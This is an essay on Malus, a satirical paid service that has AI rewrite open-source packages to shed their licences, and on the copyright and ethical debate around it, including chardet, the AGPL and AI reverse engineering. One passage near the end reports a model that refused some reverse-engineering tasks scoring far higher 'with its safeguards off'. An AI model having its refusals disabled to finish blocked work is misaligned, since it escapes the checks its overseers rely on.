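Even if the code copies nothing, its licence is a problem, because a licence is a copyright owner's permission and code written by an AI may have no copyright owner. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), traces the American position to 1965, when the US Copyright Office wrote that the crucial question was whether a person had created the work with a computer's help or the machine had conceived and executed it. The Office reaffirmed this view in a January 2025 report, which also concluded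 that prompts alone don't give a user enough control to count as the author.

The courts agree that an author has to be human. A federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025 that nobody could register the copyright in an image whose only listed author was a machine, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) discussed the chardet release alongside such legal news within days. *Thaler* doesn't settle how much work a person has to do on AI-written code to become its author, which Reed Smith lists as an open question.

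Blanchard has a reasonable claim to copyright in parts of chardet 7.0.0 because he directed the design and reviewed the result, though he says he didn't write the code by hand. Malus advertises no human contribution beyond the customer's upload, so under the Copyright Office's approach its output is almost certainly in the public domain in the United States.

The MalusCorp-0 License therefore has almost no effect there. If the code contains none of the original author's expression, nobody owns it and the customer needs no permission to use it. If it does contain some, MalusCorp can't license that part, because the original author owns it.

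The customer also can't stop others from copying the new code. A company that bought a replacement for a GPL package to build a closed product could keep the code secret and own whatever its programmers added. But if a former employee published the AI-written part, the company couldn't sue a competitor who copied it for copyright infringement. A customer replacing lodash loses nothing by this, since everyone could already use lodash.

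The position in the European Union is similar. According to FSFE, most member states told the EU's Council in 2024 that a work made entirely by AI can't have copyright, but that one with significant human input may. FSFE lists the United Kingdom and Ireland as exceptions. British law treats whoever arranged for a computer to generate a work as its author, so a British customer might need a licence. MalusCorp couldn't grant one, because it isn't a real person or company.

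The lack of an owner is a bigger problem for people who want AI-written code to stay open. As FOSS Force (2026) explains, every open source licence depends on copyright. A programmer can put the GPL on a program that an AI wrote, but without a copyright nobody can enforce it, so a company could use the code in a closed product.

### Where the chardet dispute stands

Fontana's main doubt about chardet was its new licence. In a discussion that Beasley (2026) began on the legal mailing list of Fedora, a version of Linux, Fontana questioned using the MIT licence for code that seemed to be almost entirely AI-generated. Blanchard then switched to 0BSD, which doesn't even require attribution. The switch doesn't create an owner who could grant a licence, but the lack of one hardly matters, because 0BSD has no conditions to enforce.

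The change doesn't resolve Pilgrim's objection. If version 7.0.0 still contains protected code from earlier versions, Blanchard can't put it under either licence. *You never actually own a project* argues against him that maintaining a project doesn't give anyone the other contributors' copyrights, and that changing the licence needs permission from all of them. That is true of the old code, but it applies to the new version only if some of the old code remains, which the two sides dispute.

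Some people who distribute software have been cautious. Beasley wrote that he could keep Fedora on version 6.0.0 for quite a while. Another participant in the discussion said OpenBSD had faced a similar question and decided not to accept code whose eventual licence was in doubt.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, the charity that enforces the GPL, hasn't taken a side. Bradley Kuhn, who works there and posts as bkuhn, said he was leading an analysis that would take a long time and that the charity would publish, but no result has appeared so far. Meanwhile, he advised anyone using chardet commercially to call their lawyer. The charity has also issued general advice, *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, and admits in the preamble that one statement can't solve the problem.

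No lawsuit over chardet has come to light either, and Corbet thought one would be expensive and uncertain for Pilgrim. The first ruling may instead come from a case about commercial software. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* (2026) describes a developer who used Claude Opus 5.5 to make open source replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop. The replacements are still incomplete, but Adobe can afford to sue. A ruling on them might not settle the training data objection, because Adobe keeps most of its source code secret and the model is much less likely to have trained on it than on open source code.

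### Whether the AGPL forbids rewriting

Pilgrim's argument can also be made about the AGPL, the licence that Malus's imagined customers most want to avoid. The argument would be that anyone who downloads an AGPL program does so under the licence, which requires modified versions to stay open, and that a program an AI wrote from a description of the original is in substance a modified version. The AGPL is meant to stop companies from using shared code without sharing their changes, and a rewrite lets them do that.

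But version 3 of the AGPL, the current one, defines modifying a program as copying from it or adapting it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission". A rewrite that takes only the program's ideas and behaviour needs no such permission, so it isn't a modified version under the licence. The AGPL also lets people receive or run a copy without accepting the licence, and make private copies without conditions. Even reading the source code to write a specification therefore doesn't by itself put the new program under the AGPL.

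The AGPL therefore doesn't make a rewrite unlawful if copyright law allows it. But if a rewrite turned out to contain protected code, the consequences for a company could be worse than under the GPL, because the AGPL also covers modified programs that a company runs only on its own servers.

A new licence could explicitly ban AI rewriting, but it would probably not count as open source. *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk by Fontana, who thought that proposals to ban using code to make AI models would clearly violate the Open Source Definition, the standard an open source licence has to meet. A ban on rewriting would have much the same problem.

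Commercial suppliers have more freedom to impose such terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an American appeals court enforced a contract that prohibited customers from reverse engineering a program, even though copyright law might have allowed it. A volunteer who imposed the same terms would have to discover that a company had broken them, then pay for the lawsuit.

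## How readers and commentators judged it

Anyone who wrote about Malus in the spring of 2026 had to decide whether the site was a joke and whether paying customers would get anything. Several writers assumed that answering the first question also answered the second.

| Date in 2026 | Writer | On the joke | On the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Willison | "Brutal satire", after a moment's doubt | No comment |
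| Undated, probably March | Meeker | A troll and a hoax | Fake |
| 19 March | *GPL Violation as a Service* | Sarcasm at first, then sincere | Real enough to warn people against |
| 24 March | Plagiarism Today | "Ultimately, a joke" | Running and taking money |
| 1 April | PC Gamer | "A little tongue-in-cheek" | Open to anyone who pays a small fee |
| 14 April | Marks & Clerk | Apparently a satirical warning | Described only as what Malus claims |
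| 21 April | 404 Media | "An elaborate bit of satire" | Working, according to Nolan |

A later technology news article still called Malus a mock site for a fake service, although its author had read PC Gamer's story. The article repeated the part about the joke but left out the part about paying.

### What each writer could have known

The people who called Malus a joke and the people who called it real were both partly right. MalusCorp, its customers and its opinions were a joke, but a visitor could order code and pay for it. In March nobody outside the company could easily have known both, because Nolan hadn't yet confirmed out of character that the service worked.

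Willison judged the site by its prose, which he found "too on-the-nose" to be sincere. He had also written about the chardet rewrite a week earlier, so he knew what the site was mocking. Meeker considered motive, reasoning that no real company would make such a reckless legal promise. A user of the forum Lemmy reasoned similarly from Nolan's biography that somebody with a career in humanitarian work wouldn't build such a service for real. Meeker and the Lemmy user were right that the makers didn't share MalusCorp's greed, but people may run a business to make a point even if nobody would run it for profit.

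*GPL Violation as a Service* made the opposite mistake. It found the line about shareholders who didn't invest to help strangers believable as a company's real opinion, and ended by asking readers not to use the site, in case it wasn't a joke. Dan Blanchard, who had rewritten chardet, told 404 Media that he was also unsure at first whether the site was a joke.

Jonathan Bailey of Plagiarism Today correctly described Malus as both a satire and a working business four weeks before 404 Media did. None of the writers in the table describes placing an order, though the cheapest order cost 50 cents. After 21 April, writers settled on that description. Slashdot called Malus "satirical but working", and Tangermann called it both a tongue-in-cheek jab and a real product. Both were repeating 404 Media, so their agreement doesn't make Nolan's statement any more certain.

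### Readers who missed the satire

One viewer of the FOSDEM talk wrote in the conference's chat that nearly everyone they had shown the site to hadn't realized it was satire. The viewer couldn't tell whether this meant the presentation had worked. But 404 Media reports that people on Hacker News caught on quickly. Both accounts can be true, because a forum reader who gets the joke can tell everyone else, while someone sent only a link has to work it out alone. The chat remark also covers only one person's acquaintances.

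Satire usually fails when readers don't recognize it. In 1702 Daniel Defoe published a pamphlet in the voice of a Church of England extremist who wanted to crush religious dissent. He meant to discredit such people, but a reader who took the pamphlet at face value found another argument for persecution in it, and Defoe was put in the pillory.

Nolan's aim is different. He wants open source developers to believe that companies could cheaply replace them, and a developer who thinks Malus is an ordinary start-up believes this. *GPL Violation as a Service* takes the site at face value and earnestly defends open source licences, while Meeker, who recognised the satire, told her readers there was little to fear. She had held that view for some time, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that Nolan can achieve his aim even with readers who miss the satire.

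The satire can, however, lead people to blame the wrong target. Someone who takes MalusCorp for a real villain may just want the company gone, while Nolan wanted developers to think about their own position. He seems to have noticed this problem. In *This company killed open source*, an undated YouTube video probably from late spring 2026, he gives an interview in character as chief executive. He says the company gets "love letters" from people who enjoy the joke and from people who want to know where he lives so they can visit at night. He then suggests that developers treat Malus less as a single enemy than as a caricature of the world they are starting to live in.

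In the same interview he makes his argument about labour, which most of the coverage had left out. He compares maintainers to well-paid weavers in the north of England who lost their work to machines, moved to London and ate stale bread. The presenter replies that they look forward to the stale bread. Viewers who heard the argument could still easily take it as another joke.

### An effective warning

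PC Gamer called the project a "pertinent warning" and asked what anyone could do about it. Marks & Clerk also took the underlying problem seriously. It suggested that software owners could apply for patents, which can protect what a program does, and publish less documentation, so that an AI would have less to write a specification from.

Neither suggestion helps most of the people Malus threatens. A patent costs thousands of dollars and takes years, and a volunteer who gives away a small JavaScript package is unlikely to want one. People learn to use a package from its documentation, so a maintainer who hides it to make copying harder also makes the original worse for everyone. The advice suits companies that sell software, which are presumably the firm's clients.

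Bailey warned against the stronger remedy of letting people own ideas. He thinks it would do far more harm than good, and that changing the old principle that nobody can own an idea to deal with one problem would be an overreaction. He points out that this principle already leaves some works better protected than others. Someone who had one AI summarise a novel and another write a new novel from the summary would probably still infringe, because copyright in fiction can cover characters and settings as well as sentences. Software authors have much less protection beyond the code itself.

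Later academic work supports the warning, though it doesn't show that Malus persuaded anyone. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, a paper from June 2026, describes AI as a "copyleft-laundering machine" and uses chardet to show that the danger is more than hypothetical. It concludes that rules about sharing source code can no longer serve their old purpose, because a machine can now cheaply produce source code from a description.

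By November, researchers were making such rewrites to test whether detection tools could still trace them to their origins. For *Launder-Bench* (2026), coding agents analysed existing projects, rewrote them with the source code hidden, and repaired the results by running them. The researchers caution that a low score from a detector doesn't establish that somebody wrote the code independently, which is a useful warning for anyone relying on similarity scores like the ones Blanchard published.

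### Whether paid satire is still satire

In a PieFed thread about the 404 Media article, one person wrote that a joke stops being satire once its makers provide the service and take money for it. Another compared Malus to a boss who says you're fired, then laughs and calls it a joke, even though you really are fired. *AI Clean Room Engineering* (2026), from the IT services company Hexaware, makes a similar complaint. Its writer enjoyed the fake testimonials but wrote that the fact that Malus takes money and ships code was "where the joke stops being funny".

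People pay for satirical magazines and comedy shows, so payment alone can't be the problem. There is also precedent for selling a real product as a joke. In 2014 the card game company Cards Against Humanity sold 30,000 boxes of bull manure for $6 each to mock Black Friday shopping. Every buyer received what the page described. Few people thought this made the joke less satirical, and nobody outside the sale lost anything by it.

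A Malus order does affect someone outside the sale. The maintainer of the original package loses a credit, or the right to see a company's changes, without having agreed to take part in a joke. The comparison with the boss is accurate on this point. The website can still be satire even though the package it delivers is an ordinary commercial copy, which a company can use without finding it funny.

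Nolan would reply that people would have ignored a harmless version. His critics can accept this and still object, because a stunt can get attention and still harm people who shouldn't have to bear it. Malus has brought in only a few hundred dollars, so the harm is slight. The objection would matter much more if Malus had been a commercial success. This is an odd position for a satirist, because satire usually does more good as more people buy it.

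### A business plan for someone else

*This company killed open source* raises the possibility that another company might adopt the business idea "with less incendiary commentary". One PieFed user wrote that Malus might be satire now, but that plenty of awful things had started as jokes.

Hexaware's article gives a practical reason why a serious competitor would drop the jokes. A court that finds infringement can consider what the parties intended, and duller advertising would leave less evidence of that. Nolan's open letter says the service exists to take ideas from open source and leave its authors behind, so a customer would have trouble claiming to have copied by accident. In the United States, a finding of wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work, provided the owner registered the copyright in time.

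Hexaware's writer is also the nearest thing to a commercial imitator that has come to light. After reading the open letter, he or she wondered whether the same method could help companies move their own business processes from one software platform to another. The proposed procedure has the same two parts as Malus:

1. One AI agent looks at the customer's own screens, forms and settings on the old platform and writes down the business rules. A rule might be that the system must alert somebody else if nobody responds to an incident within four hours.
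2. A second agent builds those rules on a new platform, with a different database and a different appearance. It receives nothing about how the old platform works internally.

This uses the same procedure for a much less controversial purpose. The customer wrote the rules, companies have paid consultants to do this kind of work for decades, and a firm that switches help desk systems doesn't deprive a volunteer of anything.

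Hexaware's article also uses the satire's cost figures as business material. The open letter puts a large company's annual cost of open source compliance at about $4 million: $1.2 million for scanning tools, $980,000 for responding to incidents, $850,000 for specialist staff, $700,000 for lawyers and $270,000 for managing contributors' agreements. Hexaware warns that Malus has an interest in making the burden look painful, but tells readers to treat the figures as "directional", even though they come from a parody of a sales brochure. Incident response, the second-largest item, isn't mainly a licensing cost, and a company with its own unmaintained copies might have to spend more on it.

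No other service that sells rewrites of open source packages as Malus does seems to have appeared by December 2026, though there is a free imitation, phalus. The makers of Malus didn't invent the idea. Meeker says she wrote about AI clean rooms nearly a year before the site spread, and Blanchard released his rewrite before most people had heard of Malus. The makers did supply a price list, a procedure and a lot of publicity, which presumably helped the developer of phalus.

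### "Somebody will make the money"

Michael Paulson, known as ThePrimeagen, hosts The PrimeTime. He thought taking down the site would achieve nothing because somebody would put it back up and make the money. He predicted that a successful version would kill open source software. Nolan's character says much the same on stage when he defends the plan to Ayrey.

PC Gamer replied that such a statement "can never be a moral justification", though it might still be true. That is right, because a wrong isn't excused by being easy to commit or by the fact that someone else would soon commit it. The prediction would be a better defence of a warning, since people have reason to hear early about a danger that is coming anyway, but Malus.sh could give that warning without selling anything.

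As a forecast, Malus has been more accurate about people using AI to copy open-source software than about a business selling that service, since a programmer with a coding agent doesn't need to pay a middleman. McQuaid told 404 Media that such copying was already happening. He put much of the blame on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which in his view treat the whole internet as training data and then call the output a new work with no obligations attached. Blanchard said licences had never really prevented rewrites, citing Linux and the PC BIOS. In his view, the obstacle had been the time and money they took, and AI has removed most of it. He doesn't love what this will do to the business of selling software, but doesn't think anyone can reverse it.

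Meredith Rose, a copyright specialist at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told 404 Media that much of the law assumes people work at human speed. She finds it "kind of wild" that pressing a button could now replace the labour of a clean room, but as far as she can tell, the result is technically lawful. A forum commenter discussing the open letter argued that a 55 mph speed limit that police enforce occasionally is in practice a different policy from one that a camera enforces every time, even though the sign is the same. Similarly, a rule that anyone may copy what a program does has a different effect now that copying takes minutes rather than months, and no legislature has voted for that change.

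Rose goes beyond the evidence in saying that courts accepted clean rooms partly because of the labour involved. Ayrey and Nolan also go beyond the evidence when they discuss *Baker v. Selden* on stage.

### The claim that only buyers will suffer

Meeker's post contains the most developed case for not worrying. She imagines a company that wants to keep its changes to the Linux kernel secret and has an AI rewrite the whole kernel to avoid the GPL. The company would then have to maintain an operating system alone, train every new engineer on it and find its own security flaws. She cites a Linux Foundation estimate that a private fork takes an average of 5,160 hours of labour, or $258,000, per release cycle. That is $50 an hour, which is cheap for an engineer who can maintain a kernel. Complying with the licence would cost far less, so in her view only ignorant managers would pay to escape it.

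McQuaid agrees that a copy without maintenance is a bad purchase, and calls it "technical debt" rather than liberation. But he is angry about the ethics and thinks the practice is bad for open source. He and Meeker roughly agree on the facts about the code but disagree about who is harmed.

McQuaid has the stronger argument if many companies make the mistake. A company that uses the original package may report bugs, propose fixes or hire one of its developers. If it switches to a private copy, the project loses this help immediately and doesn't get it back until the company gives up on the copy, perhaps years later. If few companies make the mistake, Meeker is right that the rest can carry on as before.

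She also chose the example that most favours her argument, the Linux kernel. The kernel is enormous and changes constantly, so the figure for private forks is a poor guide to a library of a few hundred lines that nobody has needed to change since 2019. She thinks nobody would bother to rewrite software under a permissive licence, and concludes that the site must be about copyleft. But the best-known item on Malus's price list is lodash, which has the permissive MIT licence. She is probably right that such a rewrite makes little business sense, so lodash works better as satire than as a product.

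The rest of her argument is about copyleft. She says it has been in decline for two decades because developers have chosen permissive licences, and that companies now share improvements because it benefits them, without needing the threat of a lawsuit. She points to the Linux Foundation, where the world's largest companies support joint development on a budget of about $300 million a year. But Linux is under the GPL, which weakens the example. Linux's success is compatible with her claim that companies learned to cooperate, but it doesn't show that they would have cooperated as well without a licence that made them publish their changes.

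Meeker does name one group of losers, companies that sell commercial licences to customers who can't accept copyleft terms. MySQL, a database company, pioneered this model in the 1990s. She thinks it has become rare, because most open source companies now give away a basic program under a permissive licence and charge for features that large businesses need.

### Readers who welcomed it

Some people welcomed Malus, or at least its method. One PieFed user liked the tool because public code is "just information", and thought that enforcing licences on an AI's output was like trying to own ideas. Stephan Kinsella, a patent lawyer who opposes all copyright, argued along the same lines in C4SIF's *ai clean rooms and open source licensing* (2026). He doesn't name Malus, and was responding to a video about AI clean rooms that he seems to have known only from an AI-written summary. He argues that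 open source licences exist only because copyright does, and that a clean room is a wasteful way around a bad law, since without copyright anyone could reuse existing code and nobody would need an AI to rewrite it.

The argument fits permissive licences fairly well, since they require little beyond credit, but it doesn't fit copyleft. If copyright disappeared, a company could still take a GPL program, improve it and sell it in compiled form, which people can run but can't easily read or change, and keep the source code secret for ever. The GPL uses copyright to make the company hand over the source, so abolishing copyright would remove that requirement along with the restrictions Kinsella dislikes.

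Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital rights campaigner, is friendlier to the makers. On 23 April, in Pluralistic's *The (other) problem with automatic conversion of free software to proprietary software* (2026), he called Malus an "interesting stunt" and agreed that companies would devour free software if they could. But he thinks the makers substantially overstate the risk from AI, because nobody owns the copyright in AI-written code. A company that sold him a program made by Malus couldn't stop him from giving copies away or selling them at a 99% discount. He argues that companies foolish enough to rewrite their software this way will create a vast new supply of public domain code.

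Doctorow is too optimistic about how much of that code the public would see, since a company can keep its source code secret. He also says that a seller can't use a contract to restrict public domain software, but American courts have sometimes allowed this. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced the licence on a CD-ROM of telephone listings against a buyer who put them online, even assuming that copyright didn't protect the listings. Such a contract binds only the buyer, so it wouldn't stop a stranger who found a copy.

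Doctorow's account of the remaining danger is more convincing. Companies that run GPL programs on their own servers already avoid sharing their changes. Others sell devices that contain GPL software and publish the source as the licence requires, but build the devices so that a version the owner has modified won't run. Critics call this tivoization, after the TiVo video recorder. A company that combined either method with an AI rewrite wouldn't even have to publish the source. Doctorow also imagines a troll who clones every popular free program just to confuse its users and demoralise its authors.

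He ends by defending reimplementation, which free software developers have always practised, often because they disliked the licence on somebody else's code. Meeker also criticises the old arrangement, under which companies spent millions of dollars searching their programs for copied snippets as short as five lines. She doubts that anyone gained except the firms that sold the scanning tools.

### Using the method on commercial software

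Many PieFed users wanted to use the method on companies' own software, including Windows, the PlayStation's operating system and Adobe's creative programs. One suggested a counterpart called "buenus" that would turn commercial software into AGPL software. Another thought that companies would put a stop to the practice once enough people used it against them.

In April these were mostly daydreams, because companies rarely publish their source code. By October people were acting on them. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) reports how quickly AI learned to work without the source. GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the problems on SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can analyse compiled programs they haven't seen before. Four months later GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9%, at about $13.50 per program, even though it refused some of them. With its safeguards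 off, it solved 88% at the first attempt.

PhotoCraft, an AI-built replacement for Photoshop that appeared in October, shows how to copy a program by observing its output. Its developers open real Photoshop files in the new program and compare the picture with the one Photoshop produces. The AI then works on fixing the differences. After about two weeks, the two programs matched on 146 of 170 test files. The developers rated PhotoCraft only 25 to 35% ready for daily professional use, and one reviewer found it barely usable. This method gives the AI a far better check on its work than Malus's second agent has, because the original program can be run to find out how it behaves in any situation.

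One developer ran large groups of agents for about three months and used 600 to 700 billion tokens to turn *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* back into source code. The result reproduces 99% of the game's functions. This is closer to translation than to a clean-room rewrite, so the argument that it is free of the original copyright is much weaker.

The companies have more ways to respond than volunteers do. Adobe's terms of use forbid reverse engineering, and the game publisher Bethesda cited its trademarks to demand that an AI-made version of *Fallout* be removed. American law also restricts breaking the digital locks on software. Microsoft set up a group called Xbox Labs instead of fighting people who rebuilt its games.

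So the method does work on proprietary software as well as open source, as *GPL Violation as a Service* had argued it must. This is limited comfort to maintainers, because a free imitation of Photoshop doesn't restore credit to lodash's contributors, and companies and maintainers have very different means of defending their work. If companies do persuade lawmakers to act, the result may not help open source either. Mandel and colleagues list tighter restrictions on reverse engineering as one of four possible responses, without recommending any. Restrictions broad enough to stop PhotoCraft might also cover Wine, a free program that lets people run Windows software on other systems. Wine's volunteers avoided looking at Microsoft's code, tested how Windows behaved and took 15 years to reach version 1.0.
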